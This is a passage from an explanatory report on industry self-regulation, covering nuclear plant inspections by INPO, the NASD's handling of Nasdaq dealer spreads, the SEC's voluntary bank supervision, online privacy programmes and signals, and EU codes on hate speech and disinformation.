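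Federal enforcement had gaps, so it is a less complete explanation. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by a government watchdog group, listed 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at one or more of at least 62 plants. Some were meant to fix problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. INPO's teams had also been visiting these plants for years, so the missing improvements reflect poorly on both INPO and the NRC.

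Changes in ownership explain part of the later improvement. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at the other plants over the same years. This comparison does not measure any benefit that INPO or the NRC brought to all plants alike.

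Safety improved more at the plants that changed owners, and they also generated more electricity. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman lists fewer fires, fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. The size of each effect is uncertain because such events are rare. A likely reason is that an independent company earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running, whereas a regulated utility could often recover its costs through the prices it charged.

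Hausman's result reduces the credit INPO can claim for recent gains, but it can't explain the earlier ones, because the plant sales began about twenty years after Three Mile Island, when much of the improvement had already happened.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The hole was about 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and only the lid's stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, considered the damage the most serious safety issue facing the industry (GAO 2004).

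NRC inspectors found that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998. The owner, FirstEnergy, had missed several chances to notice it and had not properly cleaned off the acid deposits. If INPO kept to its usual schedule, its teams also visited during those four years. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its teams missed the warning signs or the company ignored their advice.

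An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. A summary of its findings in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* blames the NRC, the owner and the industry for failing to follow up on earlier experience at other reactors. This finding is awkward for INPO, because spreading such lessons was one of the main reasons the utilities had created it.

INPO's own report on Davis-Besse was also confidential, but someone leaked it to the *New York Times*. INPO had concluded that the plant put production ahead of safety, and it warned utilities that the problem could be more widespread, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). The warning was honest, and it concerned a shared fault of the kind that companies may find hardest to police in one another. Without the leak, people living near other reactors would not have seen it.

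The regulator did no better at preventing the damage. The GAO report documents that the NRC's resident inspector saw evidence of rust and boric acid on the lid during a refuelling stop in 2000. But the NRC's failure led to a public list of 51 recommendations, and its managers endorsed all but two of them, according to the NRC. Outsiders could then check whether the agency carried them out.

### How much credit INPO deserves

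People inside the industry don't give INPO most of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who speaks for INPO, says the utilities' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit for improvement". *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the NEI, the industry's lobbying organisation, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. INPO and the NEI both have reasons to praise the utilities, but dividing the credit fits the evidence.

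INPO was probably a substantive measure. It gave plants regular inspections by people who knew how to run a reactor, and it gave chief executives a financial and personal reason to act on the results. It seems to have worked best on companies that were willing to improve and embarrassed to be behind. When Philadelphia Electric resisted, INPO needed the NRC's power to keep the reactors closed. Nobody has measured how much of the overall improvement was due to INPO, and that may never be possible because every utility joined.

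INPO was still inspecting plants in 2026, and it helped the NRC prepare the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But the threats that led the industry to create INPO also remain. The NRC can still close a plant, and a meltdown at a badly run reactor could still ruin the owners of well-run ones. INPO's survival therefore doesn't show that utilities would keep up the inspections without those threats.

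## Stockbrokers and investment banks: self-regulation with and without legal force

INPO had no legal powers, so it had to rely on the NRC when Philadelphia Electric resisted. American stockbrokers have a self-regulator that gets its powers from federal law, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), known until 2007 as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). It writes binding rules for the firms that fund it and can put a broker out of business. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, also began supervising the largest investment banks, under a programme they could join or leave freely. The NASD failed badly in the early 1990s, and the bank programme collapsed in 2008.

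### A self-regulator created by law

Jennings's *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry* reports that stock exchanges policed their own members long before Congress regulated the exchanges in 1934. But firms that traded "over the counter", directly with one another instead of on an exchange, had no similar body. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form one under the SEC's supervision, and they set up the NASD the next year.

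William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, said he expected the industry to do the everyday policing while the government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", and hoped never to need it. Unlike film studios and game companies, which faced a law that Congress might pass, the brokers faced an agency that already existed.

At first no firm had to join the NASD, but the law let members charge outsiders the same prices as the public, without the discounts that dealers gave one another. Since 1983 federal law has required almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. So a broker can't stay outside and still benefit from the industry's good name, as Dell did in comics. Expulsion, which the chemical association never used, means closing the business.

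FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar individuals from the industry. In *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, Tierney (2024) thinks such bars may well be justified, but asks whether they are always proportionate and whether the people affected have enough legal protection.

The SEC reviews these punishments and must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. For example, on 10 April 1996 the NASD asked to move its policing into one subsidiary and its stock market into another, and the SEC gave temporary approval the next day (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations*, 1996). The SEC can also rewrite the rules itself.

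Much of this power dates from a 1975 law, which the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes as a response to gaps in self-regulators' work. Before 1975, according to the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD, the agency could do little about a negligent self-regulator except write its own rules or cancel the body's registration. Cancelling the NASD's registration would have left nobody to do its work, so Douglas's shotgun was hard to use except in a disaster.

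### How dealers kept trading costs high

The NASD launched the Nasdaq stock market in 1971 and both owned and policed it. By the 1990s Nasdaq was the second-largest stock market in the United States. Its dealers, called market makers, each displayed a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell one.

Suppose three dealers offer to buy a share at $20.00, $20.25 and $20.50, and each offers to sell for 75 cents more. The best prices available to an investor are $20.50 to sell and $20.75 to buy. Anyone who bought a share and sold it again at once would lose the 25-cent difference, a trading cost called the spread.

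Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks avoided the odd eighths, such as $20.125 and $20.375. If every displayed price is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be narrower than 25 cents. Buying and reselling 1,000 shares would then cost an investor at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

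The SEC later found that, by convention, dealers who kept their own buying and selling prices for a stock at least 75 cents apart were expected to quote it only in quarters of a dollar. Dealers kept their prices this far apart for about two thirds of the 100 most actively traded American stocks on Nasdaq, and odd eighths made up less than 1.6% of the quotes for those stocks.

Dealers had little incentive to break the convention by offering a slightly better price. They usually filled their own customers' orders at the best price on display, even when a rival was displaying it, so a dealer who improved the price would attract few new orders and reduce everyone's profit on existing ones. Dealers telephoned anyone who improved the price to complain, and sometimes refused to trade with them. In 1989 the newsletter of a New York traders' association called such quoting "UNETHICAL". One trader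 recalled giving in to the calls as a junior because "I wanted to be accepted".

Like Lenox's lobster fishermen, the dealers had no legal power over one another, yet they followed the convention in more than 80% of American stocks in Nasdaq's main tier. Peer pressure evidently works well when the rule protects the profits of an industry's members.

The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public couldn't see. They used odd and even eighths almost equally there for the same stocks, and about 85% of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. This makes it hard to argue that the stocks were too risky or too thinly traded for narrower spreads. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had met and expressly agreed on the convention. The SEC's findings were consistent with that, but it concluded that the convention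 harmed investors anyway.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention for years. In June 1990 members of its Trading Committee discussed the "ethic" against narrowing spreads and the telephone calls used to enforce it. They decided to leave the matter to the traders' association whose newsletter had condemned narrower quotes. In June 1992 a senior executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to management. The executive recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices, but the NASD still didn't investigate.

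When Christie and Schultz's study became news, the NASD denied the problem in public and paid for research to discredit the findings. Its agreement with one outside economist let it pay $1,000 to block publication of a study, which the SEC did not identify.

Member firms held most of the seats on the NASD's board. Committees drawn largely from those firms decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged them, and approved or rejected new members. The SEC counted the formal cases the NASD brought against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

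| Violation | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a displayed price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Displaying too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Breaking trade-reporting rules | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The NASD brought six cases in four years against firms that refused to trade at their displayed prices, then 13 in 1995, after it learned that the SEC was concerned. The 65 cases over wide spreads enforced a rule that only stopped a dealer from quoting a much wider spread than the others in the same stock. Dealers could obey that rule and still avoid every odd eighth, so those cases were close to cosmetic as a response to the convention.

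The NASD was much more energetic against brokers whom the dealers disliked. Some small firms made heavy use of an automatic system that forced dealers to fill small orders at their displayed prices. The NASD listed a telephone number for reporting violations of that system's rules and sent inspectors on special sweeps. Its New York committee, mostly people from dealer firms, held up applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system. The NASD and the dealers blamed these traders for the wide spreads, but spreads did not narrow when a rule change in January 1994 reduced dealers' exposure to them.

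### What changed after the scandal

Dealers started to change before the SEC opened a formal inquiry. On 24 May 1994, as the study was making news, an NASD executive urged dealers meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns to narrow their spreads. Some then narrowed them in well-known stocks. Investors filed class actions that summer, and the SEC's inquiry began in the autumn. The convention allowed dealers to quote in odd eighths if their spreads were under 75 cents. Among stocks priced above $10, the share with dealer spreads below that level rose from about 12% before the meeting to 22% by July 1995. The publicity, the lawsuits and the investigations came too close together for anyone to say which influenced dealers most.

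The SEC's legal powers mattered more in establishing what had happened. The agency demanded recordings of traders' telephone lines, and its staff reviewed thousands of hours of them. In August 1996 it censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The NASD had already begun to reorganise on the advice of a committee led by a former senator, Warren Rudman. People from outside the industry now held most seats on its board, and one subsidiary ran the stock market while another policed member firms. The settlement went further by ending member firms' veto over which cases to bring and putting professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary hearings, although industry members still made up most of each panel. The NASD also agreed to build a record tracking each order from receipt to completion, to handle complaints about refused trades quickly enough for the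 customer to get the trade the same day, and to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and staff.

The SEC accepted that it was also responsible for overseeing the market. It had less excuse than most, because a 1963 study of the securities markets had already described dealers who refused to honour their prices, shared information about customers and only appeared to compete. The government then held its powers to intervene in reserve for more than thirty years.

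### Supervision that banks could leave

The SEC had legal authority over the investment banks' brokerage subsidiaries, but no agency had specific authority over the parent companies. Hamilton (2008), in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended*, traces this gap to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. In 2004 the SEC tried to fill it with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which let a bank volunteer its whole group for SEC supervision.

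Banks had good reasons to accept. The European Union wanted foreign financial groups to have a supervisor for the entire business, and joining the programme let the banks' European operations avoid EU oversight, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* explains. Members could also use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage subsidiaries needed. In return, the SEC could examine the parent company and set conditions for membership, but it could not make a bank stay.

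Bear Stearns was still in the programme in March 2008 when it ran out of cash and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. In September Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September, when no investment bank groups were left in it.

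Three days earlier, Cox had told a Senate committee that voluntary regulation does not work, according to the InvestmentNews headline *Cox: Voluntary regulation doesn't work* (2008). He repeated the point when he closed the programme, arguing in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the beginning. That is plausible even though Bear Stearns never left, because supervisors may ask less of a bank that can withdraw.

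But the SEC's inspector general criticised how the agency had run the programme, including its oversight of Bear Stearns and its work on risk assessments, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. Cox said the problems ultimately came from the SEC's lack of legal authority, which also put less of the blame on the agency. That lack of authority doesn't fully explain why the SEC supervised a bank poorly while it was still cooperating. Compulsory supervision didn't prevent failures either. The day before Cox closed the programme, regulators seized Washington Mutual, a savings bank that had been under mandatory federal supervision throughout.

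### How much difference the law made

Legal backing does not guarantee that self-regulation works, although people who compare such arrangements often conclude that it is decisive. In 1990 the NASD had statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, the three features that Lawfare, a publication on law and security, lists as separating bodies like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. The NASD still ignored the pricing convention for four years.

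Legal backing even made some of the damage worse. A broker who disliked how the NASD's committees treated it couldn't resign and keep trading, so the dealers on those committees had more power over their rivals than they would have had in a voluntary association.

The law did make the NASD easier to reform. The SEC could obtain the recordings, publish what it found and insist on changes, and the NASD couldn't avoid them by withdrawing. This power is more useful when harm is gradual. Investors overpaid by small amounts for years, and reform in 1996 could still fix the market, whereas a bank can fail within days, before anyone has time to correct its supervisor.

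Supervision also differed between the two cases, with industry committees running much of the NASD's enforcement and government employees running the bank programme. Dealers were still unwilling to police themselves despite the NASD's legal force, and the SEC lacked firm control over the banks even though it was independent of them.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can never replace public oversight. Responding to proposals for a similar body for AI companies, Steele also warns against a system that benefits a few established firms at the public's expense. The delayed applications in New York illustrate that danger. The industry's expertise is an advantage, as the SEC maintained after the scandal, but the dealers on the Trading Committee understood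 the convention well and had no wish to end it.

But public oversight was not enough by itself, because the SEC also missed the convention until two outsiders, Christie and Schultz, drew attention to it. They were able to find it because Nasdaq's prices were open to study. Outsiders could not have studied INPO's grades in the same way, because INPO kept them secret.

The main safeguard from 1996 may now be in doubt. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. A company can weaken its own policy with a memo, but FINRA has to file its proposal and get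 the SEC's permission, so the safeguard depends on whether the SEC still wants it.

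## Online privacy: programmes that faded when Congress lost interest

American websites in the 1990s had no equivalent of the SEC overseeing how they handled personal data. The FTC could act against a company that broke its own privacy promises, but no general law required a website to make any. Between 1997 and 2000, Congress seemed as though it might pass such a law.

In June 1998 the FTC published a survey of 1,400 websites and concluded that self-regulation was falling short. A month later its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, gave the industry until the end of the year to set up broad and effective programmes, and described to a House subcommittee the law he would want if it failed to do so. That law would require websites to tell visitors what they collected, offer them a choice about its use, let them see and correct their records, and keep the data secure. Congress passed a law on children's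 data that same year, so the threat was credible.

Pitofsky relented in July 1999 and told Congress that the industry had made enough progress to do without a law for now, the journalist Rachel Chalmers reported. He changed his mind after another survey found that only 20% of a random sample of busy websites, and 42% of the hundred most popular, met all four standards. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law, and Senator Fritz Hollings prepared a bill based on the agency's standards, according to Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000).

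The threat of legislation faded under the next administration. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". He also planned to increase the agency's resources for privacy by half and promised to enforce existing laws. Companies could still face FTC action for breaking a privacy promise, but they had much less to fear if they stopped making such promises.

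### Five programmes and what became of them

Companies founded several privacy programmes while the threat of regulation lasted. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, traces what happened to the five main industry-run programmes.

| Programme | Began | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Companies selling people's details would restrict who could get non-public information | Closed in September 2001 |
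| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Guidelines for privacy policies and their enforcement | Little activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program | 1998 | A seal for websites that passed its checks, and a service for settling complaints | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Notice of tracking by advertisers, and a way to opt out | Two full members by 2002, revived around 2008 |
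| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Model practices and advice for consumers | Handed its work to other groups in 2002 |

Gellman and Dixon count a programme as a failure if it disappeared, which would be unfair to a programme that had finished its job. The Individual Reference Services Group made a similar claim when it closed, saying that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated the information its members sold. Gellman and Dixon call that explanation deceptive, because the act covered financial institutions and had become law almost two years earlier. The members included credit bureaus such as Equifax, so the act may have affected part of their business. But Gellman and Dixon cite reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened and had lost interest in paying for the group.

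BBBOnline was the strictest and longest-lasting of the programmes that closed. It verified what websites told it and published statistics on complaints. Only 244 companies had its seal in 2000, and Gellman and Dixon suspect that the strict requirements deterred other companies.

The US government ran its own programme, Safe Harbor, which let American companies import Europeans' data if they certified that they met certain privacy standards. It began in 2000 and was still running in 2011, but it was largely cosmetic. Three studies found that companies claiming to meet the standards often didn't.

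### The Network Advertising Initiative

Advertising networks place advertisements on many unrelated websites. They use a cookie, a small file stored in a visitor's browser, to recognise that person on each site and build a profile of their interests. Few people in 1999 knew the networks existed. At an FTC workshop that November, the leading networks announced that they would regulate themselves through the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI).

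The networks spent months negotiating the rules with government staff. Under the final version, websites would tell visitors about the profiling and let them opt out, and the networks would not use identifiable medical or financial data. Either an independent body would enforce the rules, or the networks would submit to audits and publish the results.

The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised these rules but still asked Congress for a law. The NAI's members accounted for more than 90% of the industry's revenue, but the agency pointed out that self-regulation could do nothing about the remaining companies or members that dropped out. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he feared that asking for a law would give the industry a reason to stop looking for voluntary solutions.

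The table gives the number of full members, counted from the lists in World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* (the group's name is slightly wrong in the title). All the counts are for November except the last, which is for August.

| 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The World Privacy Forum notes that companies left and rejoined the NAI without apparent consequence. From 2002 they could also become associate members, who did not have to follow the rules. 24/7 Media, one of the founders, switched to this status. By 2005 there were 17 associates and only seven full members. The associates included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was notorious for installing itself without permission, and TRUSTe, which was responsible for enforcing the NAI's rules.

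Enforcement weakened too. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the promised audits. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints against NAI members, and in 2006 it stopped reporting on them separately.

The FTC returned to the subject in 2007 and scheduled a public meeting on targeted advertising for that November. Several companies joined the NAI or announced that they would, and the associate category disappeared. After the FTC proposed its own guidelines, the NAI began to revise rules it had not changed for seven years, and Google was about to join, according to ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*. In 2008 the NAI invited public comment on its draft, which it had not done with the original rules.

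This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of a threat. In most industries the threat of regulation rises and falls once, and many other things change in the meantime. Here the threat rose, fell and rose again while the same organisation was responsible for the same rules. The rules were strongest at the beginning and the end, as the preemption model predicts. The industry's commitment to self-regulation collapsed after the government stopped pursuing a law, although Swindle had worried that pursuing one would make the industry give up.

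The membership figures are weaker evidence than they appear, however. Online advertising slumped in the dot-com crash, so some members probably left because they had closed or merged. One of the 12 members listed in 2000 was also a division of another. Membership had begun to recover by 2004, about three years before the FTC's renewed interest, so growth in online advertising must explain part of the rise.

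The crash doesn't explain why 24/7 Media stayed in the group but gave up its obligations, or why nobody did the audits. It also doesn't explain why the NAI revised its rules when it did, although ClickZ attributes the revision partly to changes in technology. The threat of regulation is therefore a better explanation for how seriously the industry took its rules than for how many companies signed up to them.

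Even if fully enforced, the NAI programme would have given people limited protection. Its opt-out was a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their request not to be profiled. The opt-out also did nothing about newer tracking methods. The NAI's director, Trevor Hughes, replied that it was never meant to cover every practice, as ClickZ reported in 2007.

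### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe was better known for a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. According to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009), its founding companies preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening. Edelman tested whether the seal meant anything.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites automatically, entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found, and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a website offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. For about half a million of the most visited websites, Edelman compared the results with TRUSTe's list of members.

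Of the 924 websites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of websites without the seal. A website with the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman accounted for popularity, and when he looked only at websites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail. One TRUSTe member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it in a test received 485 messages a week.

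TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. According to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006), TRUSTe also claimed that many of the worst offenders had since left its list.

TRUSTe could also have objected that Edelman tested for things its rules allowed. A website could bombard people with email, or bundle spyware with its downloads, and still qualify for the seal. But few visitors would have known that, and many probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, so lax checks encouraged adverse selection.

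TRUSTe had little reason to check websites more carefully, because they paid it up to $7,999 a year. It revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and did not require any member to change anything in response.

BBBOnline examined applicants more closely, and only three of the 287 websites with its privacy seal failed Edelman's tests. Websites without the seal failed more often, though with so few failures the difference could be due to chance. The closer checks also left BBBOnline with a backlog of applicants and few members, and its seal programme closed while the laxer one stayed in business.

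In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that it reviewed every member each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks, and the order became final in March 2015 (FTC 2015). The FTC could act because TRUSTe had made a specific public promise, but it brought the case eight years after the first missed reviews.

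### Do Not Track

By 2010 FTC staff were considering a single setting that would let people refuse tracking everywhere. They thought it could come from a law or from "robust, enforceable self-regulation". Browser makers soon added one, called Do Not Track. When a user turned it on, the browser attached a short signal to every request for a web page, and the website's operator could choose how to respond, if at all.

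The failure of P3P, an earlier browser tool, should have been a warning. Websites using P3P published their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read, so browsers could block cookies their users would object to. A 2010 study that Gellman and Dixon cite found that large numbers of websites had misdescribed their practices, which made the blocking ineffective.

Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates spent about two years trying to agree on what websites should do when they received a Do Not Track signal. They met in a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. As more people turned the signal on, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, proposed a narrower version. Companies would keep less information about the exact pages a person visited, but could still record general interests such as travel. The working group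 rejected the proposal in July 2013, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013).

The alliance left that September. In the letter announcing the decision, Mastria (2013) complained that the group still hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant or what harm it was trying to prevent. He argued that a technical body was the wrong place to settle public policy, and that the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, had ignored its procedures. He added that the alliance already had its own programme, which put an icon on advertisements that led to an opt-out. When Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer in 2012, advertisers had also objected that a setting people had never chosen didn't express their wishes.

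Some of these complaints were fair. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy advocate who had already resigned from the group, also thought it had no clear way to make decisions. But advertisers lost nothing from a deadlock, because they could keep tracking people while it lasted. Hobaugh (2013) quotes an email in which Swire said advertisers had used him as "the most convenient excuse for leaving". The campaign group CDD's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* claims that the work would have finished a year earlier if the big advertising companies had wanted it to succeed. Most websites continued to ignore the signal.

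### A signal with a law behind it

A newer signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way. The browser adds a line to each request, as *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) explains. The difference is that a 2018 California privacy law gives residents the right to stop companies selling or sharing their data. The law covers large companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. These companies must treat the signal as a valid opt-out request under the state's rules, which the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) reproduces.

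The law also avoided the argument that had stalled Do Not Track. Legislators had already decided what people could refuse, so nobody had to negotiate a definition of tracking with the advertisers. More than half of the 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws now require or at least recommend that companies respect such signals, according to Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control*.

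Many websites still don't comply. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) found that 239 of 911 websites responded to the opt-out signal, though the law may not have covered all the others. Rijo's *Explaining GPC* (2026) reports that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. According to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), researchers say that Facebook and Microsoft ignore opt-outs too.

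Enforcement seems to make some difference. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) counted websites that posted a file about their handling of the signal. The number rose from 18 in November 2022 to 56 in July 2023, when enforcement of stricter rules began, and then stopped rising. The numbers are tiny, but the timing suggests that a few companies were preparing for the deadline.

California is adding to the pressure. Its privacy agency announced a group of enforcement actions in November 2026, according to Cookie Gate's *GPC Signal Handling*. In December the agency, now called CalPrivacy, asked for comments on further rules about the Global Privacy Control signal (CalPrivacy, 2026). From January 2027 browsers must offer a setting that sends the signal, under a law described in The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), so many more people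 will probably use it. When use of Do Not Track grew, advertisers could walk out of the talks, but companies that ignore the new signal can face a penalty.

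## Social media: moderation pledges and child-safety tools

California gave legal force to its opt-out signal after years of voluntary privacy programmes had failed. The European Union did something similar with social media, where it started with two voluntary codes and later made both part of a law. In the United States, the constitution limits what the government can make platforms remove, so moderation there has depended much more on companies' own choices.

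### The EU's hate-speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission, the EU's executive. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) describes the code as a three-page document with 12 commitments. The main one was to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and remove the posts that were hate speech. Eight more companies joined later.

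The Commission added regular tests to give the companies a reason to keep their pledges. In each test, which lasted about six weeks, charities and a few public bodies reported posts they believed to be illegal under national law. They recorded how quickly each platform responded and whether it removed the post. They sent some reports as ordinary users and others through special channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise. The first test used 600 reports and the seventh used 3,634.

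The table combines the results in the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) with those of the six earlier rounds.

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours (%) | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40 | 28 |
| May 2017 | 51 | 59 |
| January 2018 | 82 | 70 |
| February 2019 | 89 | 72 |
| June 2020 | 90 | 71 |
| October 2021 | 81 | 63 |
| November 2022 | 64 | 64 |

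The companies made their early improvement under a serious threat of regulation. When the poor first results appeared, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned them that they would have to act quickly to convince her that Europe didn't need a law. In June 2017, without waiting for the EU, Germany passed its own law, with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts. The Commission also published each company's results by name, so the tests themselves may have pushed companies to improve.

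The later decline is harder to explain. The Commission proposed a binding law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, and EU negotiators agreed on it in April 2022, in the middle of the seventh test. A company can't prevent a law that legislators have already agreed on, so the preemption model of Maxwell and colleagues predicts less voluntary effort after the agreement. But a company that expected to face the law soon had a reason to keep its reporting system working well.

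The share of reports that Twitter reviewed within a day fell especially far, from 82% in 2021 to just over half in 2022. The test ended in May and Elon Musk took over the company in October, so the mass layoffs that followed his purchase can't have caused the drop, although The Independent connected the two.

The average share of reports reviewed within a day fell from 90% to 64%, but every platform still met the code's target in 2022 because the target was only a majority of reports.

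### What a removal rate leaves out

A platform that instantly deleted every post anyone complained about would get a perfect score in these tests. Suppose charities report 100 posts, of which 70 are illegal and 30 are offensive but lawful. One platform removes the 70 illegal posts. Another removes 45 illegal posts and 25 lawful ones, leaving 25 illegal posts online. Both have a removal rate of 70%.

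The European Commission recognised part of this problem. Its fourth-round factsheet, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, called a removal rate of 72% satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be legal. By the same reasoning, the later drop to 63% could mean that platforms had become laxer or that charities had reported more borderline posts. YouTube's rate jumped from 58.8% to 90.4% in a single year, which might reflect better moderation or less concern for lawful speech, and the test can't show which. Facebook disputed 15.5% of the reports it received in 2022, while YouTube disputed 3%.

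In 2022 the removal rate for posts reported by trusted flaggers was 25.4 percentage points higher than for posts reported by ordinary users, up from a gap of 13.5 points the year before. The charities often used the trusted channel to resend a post after an ordinary report had failed, so some of the gap probably comes from platforms treating the same post differently depending on who reported it. An average across both channels therefore overstates how often platforms remove posts that ordinary users report.

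The tests also covered only posts that somebody reported, so they didn't measure how much hate speech people saw, and the Commission warned that the sample was not representative. The code was probably substantive in its first few years, since reviewing twice as many reports within a day took real work, but nobody has shown how much hate speech it kept people from seeing.

### The disinformation code

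The Commission's second code was looser because most false statements, unlike some hate speech, are legal. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. It covered political advertising, fake accounts, advertising revenue for websites that spread falsehoods, and data for researchers. Companies chose which commitments to accept and reported on their own compliance.

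Before the code was signed, an advisory group of media organisations, academics and fact-checkers complained that it had no clear commitments, no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The Commission's own review in 2020 found that companies applied the code unevenly and supplied too little data to judge its effects.

A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms now had to report every six months, using agreed indicators with figures for each country. But companies could still choose which commitments to sign, and they could leave, as Twitter did in May 2023. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's "obligations remain", because the Digital Services Act would start to bind the largest platforms that August.

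### Both codes become part of a law

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A revised hate-speech code became part of this system on 20 January 2025 (Lacourt, 2025, *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*), and the disinformation code followed in July.

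Companies still decide whether to sign the codes, but the largest signatories must now pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they keep their commitments. Regulators also use the codes as a benchmark when they judge whether a platform has dealt with its risks. The act's preamble says regulators may take into account a company's refusal to join if the company doesn't explain it properly.

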